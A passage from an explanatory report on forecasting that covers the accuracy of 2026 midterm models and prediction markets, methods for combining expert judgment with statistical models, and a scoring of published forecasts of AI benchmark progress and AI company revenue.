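A constant forecast of 57% for the Senate would have had a Brier score of 0.18, and a constant 51% a score of 0.24, barely better than a coin flip. Over the campaign, the model also scored better than the professional raters for both chambers. Morris runs FiftyPlusOne and was evaluating his own work, but a New York Times analysis reached a similar conclusion. It found that markets did no better than forecasting models for most of the race but did better near the end, when polls and forecasts had become stale, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). The human forecasters' advantage therefore came late, as it did for the G7 analysts, whose lead grew once some data had arrived.

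The results for individual races are less clear. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reports that in the newspaper's race-by-race scoring the model was more accurate than the markets at almost all horizons except the final days. But in his own analysis, the markets were slightly more accurate in individual House races for much of the summer, and the model overtook them in the fall. Most House districts have few polls, so local knowledge could plausibly help there early on. However, the markets' edge was small, and the two analyses may have combined the races differently.

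How the markets compare with models also depends on the model. On the eve of the election, both markets gave Democrats a better chance of winning the House than four of the six models Morris lists did. *The Economist*'s model gave each party about an even chance of winning the Senate.

Anyone who assumed in 2025 that Democrats would win the House because the president was a Republican would have been right, long before any of these forecasts. Democrats had won the House in nine of the ten midterms under a Republican president since 1954, all but 2002 (Fisher, 2026, *US midterms 2026*), although part of that record comes from the decades when they won the House whoever was president. In March 2026 the analyst Rachel Bitecofer forecast a very favorable year for Democrats on similar grounds (Bitecofer, 2026, *Want to Know What Happens in November?*). Her forecast, published eight months ahead,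 turned out well, but it relied mainly on a historical pattern that a model could also use.

### How little a few elections can prove

Morris reports that his model beat Kalshi for both chambers on all 95 days from 1 August to the election. But the 95 daily comparisons for each chamber all depend on a single result. Because Democrats won, whichever forecast gave them the higher probability on a given day scored better that day. A forecaster who always overestimates Democrats would have scored very well in 2026 but poorly in 2024.

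The individual races are not independent either, because a national swing affects most of them. If polls underestimate one party in Ohio, they will probably underestimate it in Iowa too. The 202 races in Rothschild's data are much better evidence than four national results, but they come from only four election years.

Graefe acknowledges that four elections limit what his study can show, and the limit is severe. Almost three-quarters of the 452 forecasts concern 2012 and 2016. Suppose that experts really do miss by 0.1 point more than the polls on average, and that this gap varies between elections with a standard deviation of half a point (an invented but modest figure). For the difference to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need

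$$\left(\frac{2 \times 0.5}{0.1}\right)^2 = 100 \text{ elections}$$

At one election every four years, that would take four centuries. The 7% difference is therefore compatible with experts being slightly better than polls, slightly worse or equally good. It is stronger evidence against experts being much better, since a large advantage should have been visible even in four elections.

### Election night

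Once voting ends, a second, much faster release cycle begins. The first vote counts can be less representative than a poll because counties report at different speeds and officials may count postal ballots separately.

Pennsylvania in 2020 is a well-known case. In the early hours after Election Day, Trump pointed to a lead of 690,000 votes there. State law had kept officials from opening postal ballots before Election Day, so many were still uncounted, and Democrats had voted by post much more often than Republicans. An analyst can project the final margin with a simple formula:

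$$\text{final margin} = \text{current margin} + \text{votes left} \times (2s - 1)$$

where *s* is the candidate's share of the votes still to be counted. If 1.4 million ballots were left, Biden needed just under 75% of them to catch up. That would be absurdly high for a random sample of Pennsylvania voters, but it was plausible for postal ballots, and analysts could check it against the ones already counted. Biden won the state by about 80,000 votes, and news organizations called it four days after the election.

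Someone who knew which votes were missing could easily beat a forecast that just extended the current count, but so could a better formula. Choosing *s* was harder, because Pennsylvania had only recently opened postal voting to everyone and there was little history to go on. Judgment therefore had a narrow but useful role, even in a very familiar kind of event.

Human forecasters can also put too much trust in the first figures. Vaughan Williams and Reade note that unreliable exit polls caused large swings in prediction-market prices within a single day in 2004. Crilly (2026) reports in *Four parties and a funeral* that Kalshi's market was calling races early all evening in 2026 while traditional forecasters held back. Early calls are less risky in a landslide, when the missing votes would have to be extremely lopsided to change the result. The exact seat count took longer to settle. Two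 days after the election, Morris put the Democrats' House total at 255–260, and news organizations had not called enough races to confirm at least 258 until 22 November.

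## Whether combining judgment and models does better than either

A forecaster who has both a model's forecast and an expert's can average them. Averaging helped in the presidential elections from 2004 to 2016, where adding the least accurate method produced the most accurate forecast, and it helped with US growth once the survey of economists was two months old. The gain from averaging and the weight judgment should get depend on how accurate the two forecasts are and how often they make the same mistake.

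### The best weight for two forecasts

In 1969, Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to choose the weights, and found that the mixture could have a lower mean squared error than either set. The best weight comes from a short calculation. Suppose judgment gets a weight of *w*, the model gets 1 − *w*, and neither is biased. The average then has an error variance of

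$$w^2 V_j + (1-w)^2 V_m + 2w(1-w)c$$

where $V_j$ and $V_m$ are the error variances of judgment and the model, and *c* is the covariance of their errors, which is positive if they tend to miss in the same direction. The variance is lowest where its slope with respect to *w* is zero, which gives

$$w = \frac{V_m - c}{V_m + V_j - 2c}$$

The table applies this to the invented release cycle from the earlier crossover example. The error variance of judgment stays at 2.25, while the model's falls from 4.5 after two releases to 1.5 after eight.

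| Releases | Correlation of errors | Best weight on judgment | Variance of best average | Variance of equal average | Variance of better forecast alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.18 | 2.20 | 2.96 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.50 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on judgment is still 0.40 after eight releases, even though the model is clearly more accurate by then. Dropping judgment at that point would raise the variance from 0.90 to 1.50. The crossover is the point where judgment's best weight falls below one half, so a forecaster who averages the two doesn't need to know exactly when it happens.

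With a correlation of 0.8, the best weight for judgment after eight releases is about 0.04, and the weighted average beats the model by less than 0.1 percent. Judgment copied from the model adds almost nothing, and giving it equal weight makes the forecast worse. After two releases, the formula gives judgment a weight above one and the model a negative weight, which in effect uses the model to estimate the direction of the expert's error. Such weights are fragile, and Jansen and de Winter kept the weights in their weighted average between zero and one.

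A poor forecast can still improve a better one if their errors tend to go in opposite directions. In an example from The Economics Network, a teaching site for university economists, forecasts with error variances of 2 and 12 combine into one with a variance of 0.77, and the worse forecast gets a quarter of the weight. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.6 between the errors, which would be unusual for two forecasters who follow the same news.

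Averaging seems to reduce error more when the forecasts are made in different ways. *Combining Forecasts* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2013) describes a study by Batchelor and Dua of 22 forecasts of the US economy. Averaging the pairs with the most similar methods reduced the typical error by 2%, compared with 21% for the pairs with the most different methods. This is a good reason to average a model's forecast with a person's before adding a second model of the same kind.

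### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Nobody knows the true variances and covariance, so forecasters have to estimate them from past errors, and the resulting combinations have often been disappointing. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 works and found that a simple average was often the best method or almost the best. In an early test by Newbold and Granger, weights that took account of estimated correlations did poorly. Stock and Watson later found a similar pattern in economic data from seven countries and named it the "forecast combination puzzle". They blamed instability, since a forecast that did well in one period or country often did badly in another.

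Estimation error also explains a good deal. If the errors are normally distributed and a forecaster estimates the weight from *T* past forecasts, the estimation adds on average

$$\frac{V^*}{T-2}$$

to the error variance, where $V^*$ is the variance of the best possible average. In the eight-release example with uncorrelated errors, $V^*$ is 0.90. With ten past quarters, estimated weights would therefore give a variance of about 1.01, compared with 0.94 for equal weights. The estimated weights don't catch up until there are 26 quarters, or six and a half years of data. After two releases, when judgment is much more accurate than the model, they catch up after only ten quarters.

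*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes Smith and Wallis's finding that estimated weights can be further from the true optimum than equal weights are. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over 50 years of research, adds that the gain from even perfect weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets of weights must differ by a surprising amount before their accuracy differs meaningfully. In the eight-release example, any weight on judgment between 0.18 and 0.62 gives an RMSE within 10% of the best.

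The problem is worst when the record is short, as with a new disease, or when a structural break has made the old errors misleading. Equal weights need no record, but *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* notes that they minimize variance and ignore bias. They stay equal even when there is evidence that one forecast is much better. Graefe and colleagues think estimated weights might be useful when there are few forecasts, their accuracy differs widely and the record is long. A common compromise is shrinkage, which moves the estimated weights part of the way toward equality. For example, a forecaster who estimates a weight of 0.8 from a short record might use 0.65.

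Clemen raises a more basic objection to combining forecasts. If two forecasts each contain useful information, it should in theory be possible to build one model that uses all of it, so averaging them amounts to admitting that nobody has built that model. This is a fair criticism of averaging two statistical models, but it is weaker when one forecast is a person's, because much soft information, such as a private conversation with a customer, never becomes a data series.

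### Half model, half manager

The simplest way to combine judgment with a model is to fix the weight of each in advance. In 1990, Blattberg and Hoch tested combinations of a statistical model and a manager's forecast in five business settings. The combination always did better than either alone, and on average it explained nine percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two. They proposed weighting the model and the manager equally as a rule of thumb.

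Armstrong's review of 30 studies, cited by Graefe and colleagues, found that combined forecasts had 12% less error than the typical forecast in the combination. Beating the typical forecast is easier than beating the best one. An equal average of two forecasts beats both only if the outcome lies between them and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. For example, if one forecast is 1 point too low and the other is 2 points too high, the average is only half a point too high. If the second is 4 points too high, the average is 1.5 points too high, which is worse than the first forecast alone.

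Neither condition is guaranteed when people and models disagree sharply. In mid-April 2020, economists and the New York Fed's model both forecast too small a fall in US GDP. The economists missed by 11 points, and the average of the two forecasts would have missed by 18. In August 2023, the outcome did lie between the economists' forecast and GDPNow's, but GDPNow was so close that the average would have done worse, missing by about 1.5 points. In both cases the average was much better than the worse forecast, so averaging is useful protection for someone who cannot tell in advance which forecast will be worse.

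### Weights that change with the horizon

If judgment's advantage fades during the release cycle, its weight in a combined forecast should fall too, as it did in the Atlanta Fed's comparison of GDPNow with the Blue Chip consensus. Jansen and de Winter estimated a separate weight for each of their six monthly forecasts. The table shows the weights on the analysts' consensus that best fit the whole period from 1999 to 2013, again using the second quarter as the example. The last column is a simple average of the seven countries' weights.

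| Forecast made in | Age of survey | Weight on consensus, US | Weight on consensus, G7 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | New | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| April | 1 month | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| May | 2 months | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| June | New | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| July | 1 month | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| August | 2 months | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The weight on judgment falls as the survey ages and jumps when a new survey comes out. A rule that only lowered this weight as the release approached would have counted the analysts too little in June. The weight has to depend on the age of the human forecast as well as the time left before the release.

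These weights were calculated in hindsight and were not stable. For one-quarter-ahead forecasts made when the survey was new, the best weight on the consensus averaged 0.29 across the seven countries before 2008 and 0.91 afterward. In Britain it rose from 0.23 to 1.00. A forecaster who entered the financial crisis with the pre-2008 weights would have relied mainly on the model just as the analysts were about to outperform it.

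Jansen and de Winter limited this problem in their real-time test by re-estimating the weights every month, but after 2008 their averages usually did worse than a new consensus alone. They also tried picking whichever combining formula and estimation period had recently done best. This was generally no better than averaging all of them, so forecasters probably can't tell at the time which way of combining to trust.

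### A survey as a constraint on a model

Surveys often cover only a few numbers, whereas a model can produce a full range of possible futures for many variables. Entropic tilting adjusts the model's whole set of futures to agree with the survey on those few numbers. *Using Entropic Tilting to Combine BVAR Forecasts with External Nowcasts* (Krueger, Clark and Ravazzolo, 2014) starts with a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), which combines the data with prior assumptions about the model's coefficients.

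1. The model simulates 5,000 paths for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates over five quarters, all equally likely.
2. The Survey of Professional Forecasters supplies a nowcast, such as growth in the current quarter.
3. A computer changes the paths' weights so that their average matches the survey, while keeping the weights as close to equal as possible.

If the condition is on average growth alone, the weight on path *i* is

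$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\gamma y_i}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma y_k}}$$

where $y_i$ is current growth on that path and γ is the number that makes the weighted average match the survey.

Suppose there are only three paths, with current growth of −2%, 0% and 2%, and the survey estimate is −1%. The weights change from a third each to 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12. If unemployment a year later is 8%, 7% and 6% on the three paths, the unemployment forecast rises from 7% to 7.5%, even though the survey did not cover unemployment. The experts' estimate of current growth has changed the model's forecast of later unemployment.

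In the last quarter of 2008, the survey's forecast for growth was −2.94%, far below the model's, and the outcome was −6.55%. Tilting the model's forecast toward the survey's moved it in the right direction. Krueger and colleagues also tried matching the variance of the survey's errors over the previous 20 quarters, which was 2.41. But the outcome was then about 2.3 standard deviations below the tilted forecast, because errors from calmer years were a poor guide to the uncertainty in a crisis. When they imposed the survey's nowcasts for all four variables together, ten of the 5,000 simulated paths received 55% of the weight, because hardly any paths resembled those nowcasts. Even so, relying on so few paths did not seem to harm accuracy over the sample.

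The full test covered 100 quarters, from mid-1988 to mid-2013, and used data as they stood at the time for series with significant revisions. Tilting systematically improved both the central forecasts and the probability distributions. For GDP growth, which depends little on the previous quarter's growth, the gain tended to disappear at longer horizons. For unemployment and interest rates, it lasted as long as five quarters. The survey's judgmental nowcasts were hard to beat for growth and inflation, but small monthly models did better for unemployment and interest rates. The 2017 journal version also reports systematic gains.

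Ganics and Odendahl (2019), in *Bayesian VAR Forecasts, Survey Information and Structural Change in the Euro Area*, applied the idea to longer horizons. Adding information from the European Central Bank's survey of expectations one and two years ahead significantly improved their model's forecasts.

Tilting gives judgment all the weight for the number the survey covers and leaves the rest to the model. This suits the Federal Reserve staff's record on growth, where they had an advantage only in the current quarter. It would have worked badly in August 2023, when the economists' nowcast was the mistaken one.

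### Pooling human and model distributions

Epidemic forecasts usually come with ranges, so combining them means merging whole distributions. In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) averaged matching percentiles from human and computer forecasts, a mixture they called "chimeric". If a model's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000 cases, and a crowd's are 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000, the combined forecast has 150,000, 250,000 and 450,000.

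*Chimeric forecasting* describes six monthly surveys, run from January to June 2021, that asked forecasters to predict US COVID-19 cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead. According to the published version, 68 people took part on Metaculus and 323 on another forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, and the researchers combined their forecasts with those of 46 models. Adding people improved the forecasts of cases but not of deaths, which fits the earlier German and Polish result. With equal weights, and using only forecasters who had answered every question, the average weighted interval score for cases fell by about 2,800, a small gain given that weekly national counts were in the hundreds of thousands for most of the period. Weights based on past performance gave no clear advantage over equal ones.

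People had skipped 71% of the forecasts by the models' deadline, compared with 34% for the models, so the researchers tried ten ways to fill in the missing forecasts. The best method reduced the score for cases by 8,624, but a different method had performed best in the preprint. There were only six surveys, so part of that reduction probably comes from choosing the best method after seeing the results.

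McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues (2024), in *Chimeric Forecasting*, instead fed human forecasts into an epidemic model. During the 2023–24 flu season, 25 people on Metaculus made 696 forecasts of when weekly hospital admissions would peak in ten US states and how high. The researchers fitted the same model twice, once to hospital data alone and once to the hospital data and the human forecasts, weighted equally. The table shows scores relative to the model fitted to hospital data alone, with negative scores meaning better forecasts.

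| Forecast | 4 weeks before peak | At peak | 4 weeks after peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of peak, people only | −0.94 | −0.85 | 4.26 |
| Height of peak, combined | −0.86 | −0.97 | −0.47 |
| Week of peak, people only | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.91 |
| Week of peak, combined | −0.66 | −0.59 | −0.25 |

People forecast the height of the peak much better than the model before the peak and much worse once the peak was in the data, as the early-judgment hypothesis predicts. The combined model was ahead before and at the peak, but its small lead afterward could easily be due to chance. For the timing of the peak, people's lead over the model grew instead.

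The combined model was also more accurate at predicting weekly admissions more than four weeks ahead, but less accurate one to four weeks ahead near the peak. It is hard to estimate from hospital data how many people can still catch the flu. Fitted to those data alone, the model tended to produce a very large estimate and forecast explosive growth. Adding the human forecasts of the peak lowered that estimate, which prevented the explosive forecasts but also made the model miss some of the real surge. McAndrew and colleagues suggest giving hospital data more weight within four weeks and human forecasts more weight beyond that.

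This evidence is limited to one season. People tended to forecast peaks that were too late and too high, but their forecasts still helped because the model's were so extreme. Here too, a simple limit based on the peaks of past flu seasons might have helped as much as people's forecasts did.

### Averaging compared with overwriting

Experts who see the model's number often replace it with their own, as the company managers did with their software's sales forecasts. This gives the expert's final number a weight of one. By the formula, that is right only if the covariance of the errors is at least as large as the variance of judgment's errors. In the two-release example, the correlation would have to be at least 0.71. Overwriting therefore suits an expert who is more accurate than the model and has already taken in most of the information in its forecast. The G7 analysts came close to meeting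 this condition after 2008, when the best weight on a new survey for the current quarter was 0.97 in the United States and 1.00 in Britain.

Combining judgment with a model can easily count the same information twice. Suppose weak retail sales have already lowered a model's nowcast from 2.4% to 2.0%. An economist who reads the same sales report and cuts the nowcast to 1.6% has used the report twice. Averaging can instead give the expert's opinion too little weight. If an expert's forecast is already 60% model and 40% independent opinion, averaging it equally with the model produces a forecast that is 80% model and only 20% opinion, half the share the expert intended.

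Forecasters should make some corrections to a model before averaging its forecast with others. In early 2025, for example, GDPNow wrongly subtracted imported gold from GDP. Averaging its nowcast with a better forecast would have kept part of this error, which forecasters could remove entirely by correcting the model.

Overwriting also makes it hard to hold anyone accountable if the organization saves only the final number. Nobody can then tell whether the expert improved the forecast, or estimate the variances and covariance needed to weight the two forecasts better. The company studies were possible because the researchers had both the software's forecasts and the managers' final figures. Clemen argues that a decision-maker who already has one forecast needs to know how much another would add, not just how the two compare.

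The same question applies to language models, which did not materially improve on the economists' consensus for GDP in early 2026. A language model that uses economists' commentary may well repeat their errors, and then even an accurate model would add little to their forecasts.

An organization can prepare for such tests by recording three forecasts on the same date: the expert's before seeing the model, the model's, and the expert's revision after seeing it. This takes more work, and the expert's first forecast may be worse without the model's help. But the organization can later check whether the revision was more accurate than a plain average of the first two forecasts. Graefe and colleagues also advise choosing the combining rule before analyzing the data, because otherwise forecasters can pick whichever rule gives the answer they want.

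## Scored forecasts of AI capability and deployment

Most tests of AI capability are only a few years old, and a new model can suddenly break the record on one. Forecasters of AI progress therefore have little past data to learn from, as at the start of an epidemic. People have published numerical forecasts of AI test scores and company revenue since at least 2021, and the target dates of enough of them have passed to make scoring them worthwhile.

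### Two trends that forecasters extend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, METR times people on a large set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

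$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *b* is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Some forecasters use the stricter 80% time horizon, which is one hour for this model.

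The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially. Its logarithm therefore lies close to a straight line, which is the scale Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses for fitting trends. Extending the line for *T* months gives

$$h_T = h_0 \times 2^{T/d}$$

where *d* is the doubling time in months. At the end of 2025, the longest time horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table extends that figure by a year.

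| Doubling time | Time horizon a year later |
|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's first estimate, in March 2025) | 16 hours |
| 109 days (models since 2024, original tasks) | 49 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024, revised tasks) | 83 hours |

The two shorter doubling times come from METR (2026), which changed its set of tasks in January. The trend forecast ranges from 16 to 83 hours, depending on which years and tasks are used. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, predicted 24 hours on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her forecast implies a doubling every 5.2 months, slower than either recent trend.

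Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, soon raised the forecast to over 100 hours after AI agents wrote a web browser and a compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months. She was using judgment to respond to evidence outside the data series. But the new forecast may be impossible to score, because the tasks behind the original series mostly took people eight hours or less, according to a progress report by METR (2026). Although METR has since added much longer tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

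The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of tests into one number. In outline, it assumes that model *m*'s score on test *k* is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_k (C_m - D_k)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how quickly scores on that test rise with capability. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. If capability rises steadily, the score on any single test follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%.

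Epoch AI fits a straight line to the scores of models that set a record when they were released. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the record has risen by 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated rates of about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. The fit is mechanical once someone has chosen where the line starts.

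That decision matters most just after a break. Suppose someone at the end of 2024 had wanted to forecast the index's record a year ahead. Only two reasoning models had set records by then, o1-mini at 136.6 in September and o1 at 142.7 in December. A line through those two points rises by 23 points a year and reaches about 166 by the end of 2025. Continuing from 142.7 at the rate before the break gives 149. The record turned out to be 155.1, about 11 points below the first forecast and 6 above the second. A person who thought growth had sped up, but by less than the steeper line implied, would have beaten both. Nobody could have made this forecast at the time, because the index did not exist yet, but judgment ought to help in this kind of situation.

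### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI analyzed the 421 responses. Five questions were about tests: RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems, where a score of 1 matches a human expert), SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), Cybench (cybersecurity contests), OSWorld (simple computer tasks) and FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics). Others were about AI companies' revenue, the danger ratings OpenAI gives its own models, and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

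The survey did not include a mechanical forecast, but a crude one is possible for the three tests that had been running for at least four months. It continues the rise from the score at launch to the starting score in the survey. A straight line would not work, since it would put SWE-bench Verified at about 120%, so the calculation uses odds, the score divided by the share of tasks failed. On Cybench, the best score rose from 17.5% in August 2024 to 35% in December, and the odds rose from 0.21 to 0.54, a factor of about 2.5. Three more four-month periods at that rate give

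$$0.54 \times 2.54^3 \approx 8.8, \qquad \frac{8.8}{1 + 8.8} \approx 90\%$$

The same method gives the other two test forecasts in the table. Public concern had been flat during 2024, so the simple rule gives a forecast of no change. For revenue, it gives threefold to fourfold growth, the yearly rate Cotra had heard from other sources.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Simple rule | Outcome |
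|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | – | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 95% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 90% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 54% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $14–19 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

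On the three benchmarks with a usable trend, judgment and the simple trend rule were about equally accurate. The median forecast missed by an average of 13.2 points and the trend by 13.6. Forecasters did better than the trend on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, but much worse on Cybench. The comparison is weak because each trend rests on only two scores, often from different test setups, and the trend rule was chosen after the outcomes were known. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in mid-2025.

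Soft information seems to have caused part of the Cybench miss. Many respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because those scores might bring scrutiny. Others said the test looked hard, and they did not extend the existing trend. Respondents also considered companies' incentives on SWE-bench Verified. They expected developers to train specifically for that test, and the median forecast was too high.

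Judgment did best on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Both tests had come out only weeks before the survey, so they had almost no history, yet the median forecasts were nearly exact. Any formula fitted to FrontierMath's two available scores would have given a misleading forecast. The record had jumped from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and continuing at that rate would have taken it to nearly 100% within months.

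But the FrontierMath median combines forecasts made before and after o3. Epoch AI reports that the median of the earlier forecasts was around 30% too low and the median of the later ones around 10% too high. The 40% figure was so accurate partly because these errors offset. The official RE-Bench result came from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher. Some respondents also predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is the maximum possible.

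Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. These ranges contained the outcome 70–87% of the time for the five tests, which is fairly close to 80%, but 58% of the time for revenue.

### Why the revenue forecast was so low

The median revenue forecast was little more than half the outcome. The question asked for annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. People may have forecast the total for the year instead, which would be lower for a growing company. Cotra says she misread the question this way, but she thinks she got her $17 billion by multiplying the survey's starting figure, which was annualized, so the misreading may not have changed her answer. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year.

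The starting figure itself was out of date. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, four months before the survey. By the end of the year, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. If respondents simply multiplied the figure they saw, the shortfall splits into two parts:

$$\frac{30.4}{16} = \frac{6.4}{4.7} \times \frac{30.4/6.4}{16/4.7} \approx 1.36 \times 1.40 = 1.9$$

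Respondents expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, and it grew by a factor of 4.8. This underestimate of growth accounts for a factor of 1.40 in the miss and the old starting figure for a factor of 1.36, so each was responsible for about half. With the correct starting figure, the same growth forecast would have given about $22 billion.

A trend model would also have forecast too low, since growth by a factor of three to four gives $14–19 billion from the old figure and $19–26 billion from the correct one. Judgment did about as badly as this simple rule, apparently for the same reasons. Someone who knew the industry could have made a broken-leg correction by noticing that the starting figure was stale, but there is no sign in the median that many did.

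*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was much closer. It put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $18 billion by the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the outcome was about $20 billion. The scenario's creators wrote it a few months after the survey, had newer figures to start from, and forecast revenue for only one company, so this isn't clear evidence that they judged growth better.

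### Other forecasts, mostly too slow

The median forecasts in the 2025 survey were unusually close to the outcomes. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid a group of skilled forecasters to predict AI performance on four tests. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best score was 6.9% when the forecasts began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the score reached 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, predicting 57.1% when the outcome was 67.5%. On two image-recognition tests, they missed by less than five percentage points.

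The MATH benchmark was only a few months old in 2021, so forecasters had hardly any trend data and relied on judgment. Their forecasts were poor, only slightly more accurate than assuming no change.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared subject experts with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting mostly geopolitical questions. Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts' knowledge of the field seems to have helped a little, but not enough to make their forecast useful.

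*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with events and estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, their preliminary estimate was 75%. The scenario had the top SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted.

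Their grade for time horizons depends heavily on which predicted trajectory is used for comparison. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the trajectory that best represents their model of early 2025, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. The scenario described the future its creators thought most likely, which was faster than their median expectation, so they should have expected it to run somewhat ahead of events.

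The broadest recent comparison is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd joined an expert panel on AI in August 2025, and he compares its forecasts and his own with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
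| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most of the panel on the first two questions, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that on a steady exponential path a score takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. This is a version of the bias that experiments on growth curves have found.

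Forecasting between the old and new trends is reasonable after a possible break. It would have worked well with the two early reasoning models on the Epoch index, where the new trend line was too steep. It failed for Todd because the new trend was right. His forecasts improved once he adopted that trend at the end of 2025, so he corrected the error largely by using less of his own judgment.

Mathematics produced the largest misses. At the end of 2024, over a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Cotra had predicted in January 2026 that AI probably still would not write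 a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal that year. None of these forecasters had a trend line for original mathematics.

In Todd's assessment, company leaders did best. They were slightly too optimistic, and someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. They may have had soft information, since they see models before the public does, but they also have a commercial reason to predict fast progress whatever they know. When almost everyone else underestimates the pace of progress, a habitual optimist looks well informed, just as a habitual pessimist does in a recession.

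### When the trend and the forecaster were both wrong

Cotra's forecast of the Epoch index for 2026 is a clean example of judgment that followed the trend. When she made it, the record was 154, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year. The arithmetic is

$$154 + 15.5 = 169.5$$

and Cotra forecast 169. Later revisions make no difference to this, because the revised record of 155.1 and the revised rate of 14 points a year also give 169.

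The record reached 169 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, which scored 174. With seven weeks of the year left, the record was already five points above both the trend and the forecast, or about four months' progress at the old rate. Refitting the trend did not help much. With data up to 1 September, Epoch AI's trend gave 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1 that only just included the new record.

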